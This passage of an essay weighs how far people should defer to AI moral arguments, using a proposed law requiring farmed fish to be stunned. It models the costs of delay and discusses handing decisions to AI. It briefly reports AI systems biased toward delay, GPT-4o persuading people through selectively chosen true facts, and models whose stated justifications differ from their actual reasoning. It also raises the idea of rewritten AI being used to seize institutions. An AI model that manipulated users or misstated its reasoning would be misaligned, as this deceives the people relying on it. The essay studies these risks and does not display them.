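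Lange argues that people should not defer to an AI system at all if the question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable, if there is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors, if an equally reliable authority disagrees, or if they hold evidence the system probably didn't consider. A moral verdict almost always meets the first condition, because nobody has a list of correct moral answers on which to test a model. Physiologists can, however, check an AI's summary of the research on fish. A reader may therefore rely on the AI for what happens in a fish's brain, but has to judge for themselves whether it is seriously wrong to cause that.

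### When the AI says to wait

Anyone who discounts an AI's argument for reform has to discount its arguments for delay in the same way. Cheung and colleagues (2025, as described by PsyPost) found stronger omission bias in AI models than in people. A minister who asks such a model whether to bring in the stunning law now or commission another study should therefore expect advice that favours the study.

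The likelihood ratio shows how much to allow for a model's tendency to recommend waiting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model recommends waiting in 90% of the cases where waiting is right and in 70% of the cases where acting is right. Its advice to wait then has a ratio of about 1.3, which makes it very weak evidence. Its advice to act has a ratio of 3, because it gives that advice in 30% of the cases where acting is right and only 10% of the cases where waiting is right. Advice is stronger evidence when it goes against the adviser's known leaning. Newer models may lean less or lean the other way, but the same calculation works for any model whose leaning has been measured.

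An AI may also encourage delay without mentioning it. In their second experiment, Lyu and colleagues had 274 Americans work through the moral dilemmas, some alone and some with one of the two versions of GPT-4o. Everyone then judged eleven new policies that a local government might adopt, from compulsory organ donation to restrictions on guns, none of which had come up in the conversations. The rule-based version strengthened people's attachment to moral rules, which made them less willing to vote for any of the policies. The version that reasoned from consequences had no consistent effect.

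Lyu and colleagues interpret this as a preference for leaving things as they are, since voting for a new policy feels like taking responsibility for it. That may be right, but most of the policies involved killing, coercion or surveillance, which people who care about moral rules might reject even if the policies were decades old. To tell which explanation is right, the researchers would have to describe the same policies as existing law and ask people whether to repeal them. A rule-based model might well support change in the treatment of fish if its rule forbids cruelty.

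Users often try to argue AI systems into things, so Anthropic has had to decide how its own model, Claude, should treat arguments it can't answer. In January 2026 the company published a constitution describing how it wants Claude to think and behave. Under the constitution, Claude may reach novel and controversial conclusions when it thinks about ethics, but should have a strong default towards conventional behaviour. If Claude reaches a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation, it should take this as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however compelling it seems. The constitution also includes a short list of things Claude must never do. Faced with a strong argument for doing one of them, Claude can grant that the argument is interesting and still decline.

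This policy is milder than that of Alexander, who would refuse to change even his beliefs, but it is stricter than a government needs. Anthropic chose it partly because Claude often can't verify what people tell it, some people try to deceive it, and all copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. A government can call witnesses, take several months to decide, and repeal a law that turns out badly.

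The distinction between customs and shared values is still useful. The argument about fish goes against a custom, but it relies on a value most people already hold, that it is wrong to cause severe suffering one could easily prevent. Accepting the argument for compulsory sterilisation meant setting aside a value, that the state shouldn't cut into people's bodies against their will. A reader in 1927 who followed Anthropic's rule would have gone no further with that argument. The rule is less help when people disagree about what the shared values are. Planters, for example, thought respect for property was one of them and that abolition violated it.

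### Checks that raise the ratio

Some things would make a convincing argument better evidence, and most of them take weeks or months. Rereading it for another six years wouldn't help.

The easiest check is to ask an AI for the opposing case. In a fresh conversation, it can write the strongest defence it can of killing fish without stunning, with the same length and effort as the original argument. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have built a prototype called CONSIDER that presents people with an AI-written case against their own moral position. They take their reasons from John Stuart Mill, who thought that an opposing view might be true, might be partly true, or might at least help people understand why they disagree with it.

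A reader who finds both cases equally convincing has learned that their ratio on this subject is close to 1, as Alexander found with ancient history. If the case for stunning still looks clearly better, that is evidence for it. Readers could measure how strong that evidence is by practising on old scientific disputes whose answers they don't know but can look up. Someone who picks the right side 75% of the time after reading both cases has a ratio of 3.

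But an AI may not put equal effort into both sides. GPT-5.2 wouldn't make a proper case for conspiracy theories, and a model trained to oppose cruelty might write a weak defence of the fish farms. That weakness would come from its training, so it wouldn't be evidence that the farms are wrong. So the farmers' association should write a defence as well.

It also helps to question the AI instead of just reading its conclusion. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, conversations with the AI persuaded people who received no feedback of true answers 81% of the time and of false ones 48% of the time. When the AI only stated its answer, the figures were 25% and 32%. They had not predicted this result and found it while exploring the data, so it needs replicating.

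Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, offer a systematic way to question an AI's arguments. They asked nine models about 200 moral dilemmas and classified the kind of argument each model used, such as an argument from consequences or from analogy. Each kind has standard critical questions. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely those consequences are. The models had to answer the questions, and two AI judges scored the answers.

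The models mostly defended their verdicts well, and when they failed, their reasons were usually relevant but not sufficient. On at least a fifth of the dilemmas, every model justified its verdict with a different kind of argument from the one it had used to reach it. An AI's published argument may therefore not be what led it to its conclusion, so it is worth asking for its original reasoning too. But the method measures how well a model can defend a verdict, and two models could score highly for opposite verdicts.

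Independent reconstruction is slower but gives stronger evidence. A government could give the facts about slaughter to several groups who haven't seen the AI's text, and ask them an open question about how farms should kill fish. If three groups each provide a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and their errors are unrelated, together they provide about 3.4, which raises a 5% probability to 15%. Three copies of one model would provide little more evidence than one copy. Models from different companies are better, but they were trained on much of the same writing, so at least one group should be made up of people, preferably including some who have worked on a fish farm.

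We learn the most by testing the factual premises. Suppose we think there is an 80% chance that fish suffer, a 70% chance that stunning works cheaply on real farms, and a 90% chance that the moral claim is true, namely that it is seriously wrong not to prevent such suffering. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 50%. Suppose physiologists then measure the brain activity of carp and salmon after stunning on working farms. A good result might raise the chance that stunning works cheaply to 95%, and the chance that all three claims hold to 68%. A bad result might lower them to 5% and about 4%. Our impression of how well the argument is written could not justify a change that large.

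An AI can mislead people with accurate claims, so checking each claim isn't enough. When Costello and colleagues allowed GPT-4o to use only truthful arguments, it still made people slightly more inclined to believe conspiracy theories, largely by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. So the physiologists should also ask what the argument about fish has left out, such as whether the handling before stunning hurts the fish more than the slaughter.

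No measurement can test the moral premise, but most people accepted it before any AI wrote about fish, so the AI's persuasiveness has very little to do with why they accept it.

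## How long is it worth waiting?

Two people can believe equally strongly that the fish argument is right and still disagree about the review, because they compare different costs. A short calculation can bring those costs together. It uses six quantities:

- *p* is the probability that killing fish without stunning is seriously wrong
- *h* is the harm the practice does each year if it is wrong, after subtracting what stunning would cost to run
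- *b* is the yearly loss from a needless reform, such as electricity and labour that achieve nothing
- *K* is the one-off cost of reforming, mostly machines and training
- *U* is the cost of undoing the reform, such as compensating farms or helping them to reopen
- *T* is the length in years of a review that settles the question

### The longest review worth waiting for

If the practice is wrong, waiting lets the harm go on for *T* more years, and if it is not wrong, waiting does no harm. The expected harm from waiting is therefore *phT*.

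A country that acts now still holds the review, but its farms use the machines in the meantime. If the practice is wrong, acting early wastes nothing, since farms would have had to buy the machines anyway. If it is not wrong, the country has lost *b* in each of the *T* years of the review, spent *K* for nothing and must pay *U* to switch back. The expected cost of acting now is (1 − *p*)(*bT* + *K* + *U*).

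The break-even delay, *T\**, is the length of review at which these two costs are equal:

- *phT\** = (1 − *p*)(*bT\** + *K* + *U*)
- *T\** = (1 − *p*)(*K* + *U*) / (*ph* − (1 − *p*)*b*)

Suppose *h* is 100, *b* is 10, and *K* and *U* add up to 400. A year of the harm, if it is real, is then ten times as bad as a year of needless stunning, and reforming and then undoing the reform is as bad as four years of the harm. The table gives the results for four readers, who started with a belief of 5% or 50% and gave the AI's argument a likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 10.

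| Chance that the practice is wrong | Two-year review: cost of waiting / acting now | Six-year review: cost of waiting / acting now | Break-even delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3% | 15 / 389 | 44 / 426 | none |
| 34.5% | 69 / 275 | 207 / 301 | 9.4 years |
| 60% | 120 / 168 | 360 / 184 | 2.9 years |
| 91% | 182 / 38 | 545 / 42 | about 5 months |

The break-even delay is the longest review worth waiting for, not a recommended length. The reader at 60% should wait for a review that takes two years. If it will take six, the same reader should want stunning to begin now and the review to continue alongside it. Waiting for a longer study means more fish are killed without stunning, which counts against the common argument that a question needing six years of study is too uncertain to act on.

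If the probability that the practice is wrong is 34.5%, the practice is probably not wrong, but a review of more than 9.4 years would still not be worth waiting for, because the harm is large if it is real. At 7.3%, waiting is better however long the review takes. For this reader, each extra year of waiting adds 7.3 units of expected harm, while each extra year of stunning adds 9.3 units of expected waste, so acting never becomes the better choice. This happens whenever *p* is below *b*/(*h* + *b*), which is about 9% here.

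The result depends heavily on *h*. Someone who thinks a fish's pain matters much less might put *h* at 20, and at 60% their break-even delay would be 20 years. They disagree with the others about how much a fish's pain matters, which is not status quo bias, and they should say so instead of talking about the review.

Delay also saves farms interest on the machines. With *K* at 300 and an interest rate of 5%, this saving lengthens the break-even delay at 60% from 2.9 years to about 3.4.

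### A review that changes nothing

Few reviews settle a moral question completely. To see how much an imperfect review is worth, suppose *K* is 300, *U* is 100, and the decision will matter for twenty years after the review. A stunning law is then worth its price if *p* is above about 23%, the point at which the expected harm it prevents equals the cost of the machines plus the expected waste.

Suppose the review gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. If it clears the farms, a reader who was 60% confident in the case against them should become 27% confident. That is still above the 23% needed to favor the law, so the reader should want the law whatever the review finds. Waiting four years for the review would lose 224 units in expectation and gain nothing.

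If the review is right 90% of the time, a finding in favor of the farms lowers the same reader's confidence in the case for reform to 14%, and the reform is no longer worthwhile. This review is worth waiting about 1.4 years for, half as long as a review that is always right.

The 80% review may be valuable to a reader who starts at 34.5%, because it would move them down to 12% or up to 68%, and they would want a different law in each case. So before a review begins, ministers should say which findings would make them drop the reform and which would make them adopt it. If they can't name any, the review can't help them decide, though it may still help them explain the decision.

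Delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty, according to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis. Hanemann (1989) proved in *Information and the concept of option value* that the extra value waiting gets from keeping a choice open can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole.

### What nobody can take back

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this case for waiting for land development. They argued that a society has a stronger reason to postpone a development it can't reverse if it expects to learn more about the consequences.

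The OECD illustrates the idea with a forest that people could clear for farming. Preserving it is worth 320 in total if it turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't. Leaving it alone at first and clearing it later is worth 140. Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely and clearing it at once would bring 200. Preserving it for ever is worth 190 on average, so a simple comparison favours clearing it at once. But people who wait can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 230 on average. The extra 30 is the quasi-option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible decision until people know more.

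Irreversible acts can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, defend the 1974 argument against a critic but stress that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of acting, which people must still weigh against the costs. In their version, immediate development is right if its benefit before the information arrives is larger than the expected loss from being stuck with a mistake. The later benefits of a good development don't affect the timing, because people who wait get them too. Likewise, an advocate of stunning can argue for haste only from the suffering during the review, not from the good that stunning will do over the next century.

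In the forest example, the present state is also the flexible one, so the two are easy to confuse. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a principle of giving something up to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while new information comes in. With fish, a government can stay flexible without freezing the status quo, because it can pass a stunning law and repeal it later. The sacrifice is worth making to keep the ability to change one's mind, so the fact that a practice already exists doesn't justify giving up anything more.

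The reform may still be partly irreversible. Suppose the farms that close never reopen and no later parliament repeals the law. *U* is then prohibitively high, but the loss is finite, because the country bears the needless cost of 10 units a year. This raises the break-even delay at 60% from 2.9 years to 3.6 if the cost lasts twenty years, and to more than nine if it lasts a century. People who want a longer review because the reform would be permanent should therefore say how long they expect its costs to last.

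Waiting can also close off choices. OECD gives the example of climate policy, where a society that acts can't recover the money it spends and a society that waits can't reverse the warming. In the fish case, the pain of each fish can't be undone, but *h* already includes that. The chance to reform could also disappear, a risk that *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* raises about delay in general. Something like this happened when a new cabinet withdrew the Dutch bill against mink farming.

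Suppose there is a 10% chance that the majority now willing to require stunning will be gone after a two-year review, and that no reform will then pass for twenty years. If the practice is wrong, the lost reform would have prevented 2,000 units of harm at a cost of 300 units for machinery. For a reader who is 60% confident that the practice is wrong, this raises the expected loss from waiting by 102 units, from 120 to 222. A similar chance that parliament fails to repeal a needless law raises the expected loss from acting by only 4, to 172. So a small political risk is enough to make acting now better than waiting two years.

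Option value can also matter less than the quantities people already argue about. The OECD reports a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests in which Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than other questions of value, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. For fish, too, settling how bad the suffering is would often help more than refining estimates of the value of delay.

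### Counting one side as a loss

People seem willing to pay a lot to keep a choice open. The OECD describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. Respondents valued the chance to delay the decision by a year and learn more at over 75% of the average amount they would otherwise pay for the improvement. Perhaps they expected to learn a lot, but some of that 75% may be reluctance to commit to anything new, which would look the same in a survey.

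Status quo bias could also enter the calculation unnoticed, because loss aversion would make people count the farms' spending as a loss and the pain that stunning would prevent as only a forgone gain.

Suppose someone gives everything on the farms' side (*b*, *K* and *U*) twice its proper weight. The break-even delay then rises from 2.9 years to 6.2 at a probability of 60%, and from 9.4 years to more than 24 at 34.5%. The probability below which no review is too long rises from 9% to 17%. This person might sincerely ask for six years after a careful calculation, without any attachment to the old way of killing fish.

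Whether something counts as a loss or a forgone gain often depends only on how it is described. Bostrom and Ord mention that credit card companies lobbied to have the gap between cash and card prices called a "cash discount" instead of a surcharge, presumably because customers mind a surcharge more. Even doctors, like patients, changed their preference between surgery and radiation for lung cancer when researchers described the results as deaths instead of survivals.

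We can use this to check our own estimate by rewriting the account so that the harm to the fish is a loss that farms inflict every year and the cost of stunning is a saving that farms give up. If we then want a shorter review, our estimate depended partly on the wording. Anyone who defends the double weight because doing harm is worse than allowing it must also double the harm that farms do to the fish.

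Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake and leave costs out. Someone who forgets that undoing the law costs 100 will get a break-even delay of 2.1 years instead of 2.9, and someone who assumes that a mistaken law would cost nothing will see no reason to wait.

### Starting with the new farms

So far the choice has been between stunning every fish now and stunning none until the review ends, but a government could also start with part of the industry. In the calculation above this could never be the best choice, because half a reform would do half the good at half the cost. If waiting is better than acting for the whole industry, it is better for each half too. Fisher and Hanemann note that the best choice in their example is also always all or nothing, because benefits are proportional to the amount of development.

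Real costs aren't proportional, because a new farm has no old equipment to scrap and no old routine to change. Suppose a fifth of the fish will pass through lines that are new or about to wear out, and that for these lines reforming and going back would cost 20 units instead of their proportional share of 80. For the reader at 60%, the expected costs are:

| Policy | Two-year review | Six-year review |
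|---|---|---|
| Wait everywhere | 120 | 360 |
| Stun everywhere now | 168 | 184 |
| Stun on new lines now, wait elsewhere | 106 | 301 |

Starting with new lines is the best of the three options if the review takes between about nine months and 3.4 years. The reader at 34.5% should also choose it if the review will last more than about 2.3 years. That reader has good reason to wait out a six-year review before requiring machines on existing farms, but not to let new farms open without them in the meantime.

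Partial steps can also produce information. According to Fisher and Hanemann, sometimes the only way to learn about an irreversible development is to do some of it, as when an oil company drills exploratory wells off the coast of California, and this strengthens the case for doing a little. In other cases separate research, such as biological studies of the medicinal uses of native plants, will provide the answer, and the usual reason for postponing still applies. They think the second situation is more common, and add that even when people must act to learn, it matters how much they have to do before they learn enough.

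The fish review involves both kinds of learning. Physiologists can study whether a dying carp suffers without any change in the law, but no one can find out how often the machines fail on a wet floor at five in the morning unless some farms use them. A dozen farms would probably be enough, which is a reason for a trial rather than a general law. If the trial finishes the review in two years instead of three, the reader at 60% should expect it to prevent another 60 units of harm.

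The first step could end up being the only one. Ministers who have required machines on new lines may feel they have dealt with the subject, and the remaining farms may find it easier to ask for more time. On these numbers, the partial step saves only about 14 units over a two-year review, but loses 48 if it delays the rest of the reform by a year. The law that sets the first step should therefore also set a date for deciding about the other farms.

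### Waiting ten thousand years

Toby Ord, who helped to design the reversal test, has also proposed one of the longest review periods suggested so far. He and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill call it the long reflection. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects descriptions of the idea, including one from the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Humanity would spend perhaps tens of thousands of years working out what is ultimately of value before making an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to spread to the stars. Estimates of the time needed range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of perhaps a million years.

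An expected-value calculation can support delaying the settlement of the galaxy to reflect on our values, even though this sounds like extreme status quo bias. Suppose that each year of delay loses a hundred-millionth of the value of the future, and that settling now, with our present values, has a 10% chance of permanently losing half of that value. The expected loss from settling now is 5%, which equals the loss from five million years of delay. If reflection would remove the danger, it is worth waiting up to that long.

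Almost none of this applies to the fish. Delaying decisions about the galaxy does little harm because the stars will still be there, while a mistake would do great harm because nobody could correct it. Farms are killing the fish this year, and a government can repeal a slaughter law for a modest sum. The long reflection therefore doesn't justify postponing an ordinary reform, because the numbers that support waiting in the case of the galaxy don't apply.

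The economist Robin Hanson thinks the proposal is bad even for the stars. In Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. Many small choices are connected, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost.
2. Preventing such changes for centuries would take much stronger global coordination than preventing a nuclear war, and would amount to a world government.
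3. People would get used to a static world of discussion, and many would come to think it ideal.
4. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto the end, and the period might last for ever.

Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, an essay on MacAskill's version, also raises the concern that restricting physical progress could weaken people's ability to reason and make moral progress.

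In a discussion under Dai (2026), *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that Hanson was attacking a straw man. Ord said that he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building a superintelligence or spreading humanity through the galaxy, and not to ban all new technologies and choices until the reflection ended. Ideally he would allow thousands of years for it, and he calculates that humanity could take up to millions of years before it started to lose an appreciable part of the future.

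This answers Hanson's second step fairly well but not his first. Someone has to decide which changes are radical, and small ones can add up. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion, one contributor suggested allowing changes that are very hard to reverse as long as they are reversible in principle. Another replied that if we allow reversal to be hard enough, nothing short of extinction is clearly irreversible. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, like *U*, so a rule that delays only irreversible steps needs a threshold, and people will argue about where to set it.

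Hanson's third and fourth steps are also relevant to much shorter reviews. A review can itself become a status quo, with its own staff, habits and defenders, and if it can't end until everybody is satisfied, the least satisfied person controls the law. Parliament can prevent this by setting an end date and deciding in advance what happens if people still disagree.

Wei Dai's own proposal starts from the gloomier view that humans are too flawed to build very powerful AI safely, and that more time to think would not be enough to fix the flaws. The flaws he lists include being bad at philosophy, not realising it, and being easily misled by plausible philosophical arguments. He hopes a long process of correction might succeed because humanity has, rather mysteriously, made moral progress in the past.

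That hope is a reason to continue with ordinary reforms during the long wait, since past progress came partly through them. A commenter on Dai's post suggests starting with changes that nearly everyone agrees are not unethical, such as ending poverty or replacing factory-farmed meat with plant-based food that tastes just as good, though the commenter wasn't sure nearly everyone would agree about the second. Stunning farmed fish before slaughter might come closer to universal agreement, since people could go on eating the same fish.

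### Letting the AI decide

Others think the answer is to give the decision to a better judge. Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could become more virtuous than people and far more intelligent, and that events may soon move too fast for human decisions. He wants them to be systems that go on examining their values, because fixing the values of the present century would be like letting ancient Egypt fix ours. He would not start yet. Before people hand over most important decisions, he wants the systems to meet six conditions:

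- strong evidence that they have no hidden aims
- skill at philosophy and a real interest in moral truth
- willingness to change their values for good reasons, without fixing them for ever
- stable preferences that change only for good reasons
- enough intelligence for the decisions they would take over
- a record of good decisions where less is at stake, such as running a company, and then a period of advising people on the biggest ones

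Many people would prefer a permanent human veto. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to letting a beginner veto the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion. People would also be most likely to veto the reforms they most needed, because the moral errors that remain are the ones they least want to correct.

We can use the fish numbers to work out when he would be right. Suppose an AI judges reforms correctly 95% of the time and people 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the AI decides alone, it misses 5% of good reforms and adopts 5% of needless ones. If people must also approve, 24% of good reforms are missed and 1% of needless ones are adopted. Suppose also that the reform has a 60% chance of being right, and that the loss is 1,700 from missing a good reform and 500 from keeping a needless one. The expected loss is then 61 if the AI decides alone and 247 if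 people have a veto.

Keeping a human veto is better when a mistaken reform would be disastrous. If the mistake would do 50,000 units of harm instead of 500, the expected loss is about 1,050 when the AI decides alone and 445 when people can veto its decision. So even someone who trusts the AI more than people has reason to keep a veto over drastic, irreversible acts, and less reason to keep one over a law requiring animals to be stunned before slaughter.

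All of this assumes that we know the AI is right 95% of the time. Readers challenged this assumption in several ways when they replied to the essay in the newsletter of Forethought, the research organisation that published it. One argued that states and companies can rewrite an AI's character, so whoever controls the systems could first make them virtuous, wait for society to hand over its institutions, and then seize those institutions all at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that he supports deferring only to AI that really is wise and virtuous, and that systems influenced by a company or state presumably wouldn't be. The reader objected that wisdom and virtue don't protect an AI from someone who can rewrite it.

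Another reader asked an AI to criticise the essay and posted the result. Its most serious objection was that nobody can check whether an AI has superior moral judgment without already knowing the right answers. Bentham's Bulldog accepts in a later essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, that this is the hardest part, because people can't generally verify the answers to philosophical questions. He thinks AIs that do philosophy well are reasonably likely but not guaranteed. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him on Forethought's podcast, doubted that AI systems could evaluate themselves well enough to solve this verification problem.

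The critics also doubt that people could take power back. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that an early handoff should include a legal process for doing so, comparable to a constitutional convention. But someone would have to enforce that process, which might be impossible once AIs controlled the infrastructure. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* recommends keeping human institutions in working order in case the AIs hand decisions back.

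A society can also hand over a decision to an AI without announcing it. *Types of Handoff to AIs* (Kokotajlo, 2026) distinguishes trusting an AI that could betray you from letting it make decisions, and counts signing whatever the AI recommends as letting it decide. A minister who can't explain the fish argument and signs the stunning order because the AI advised it has handed over the decision.

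A country can require fish to be stunned on new lines without trusting AIs with anything or settling whether they should govern. The law might help with the last of the six conditions, because little is at stake compared with the future of humanity. Nobody can check whether the AI's moral verdict is right, but before the trial begins the AI could predict how many carp each machine will leave awake, and the inspectors could then count them.
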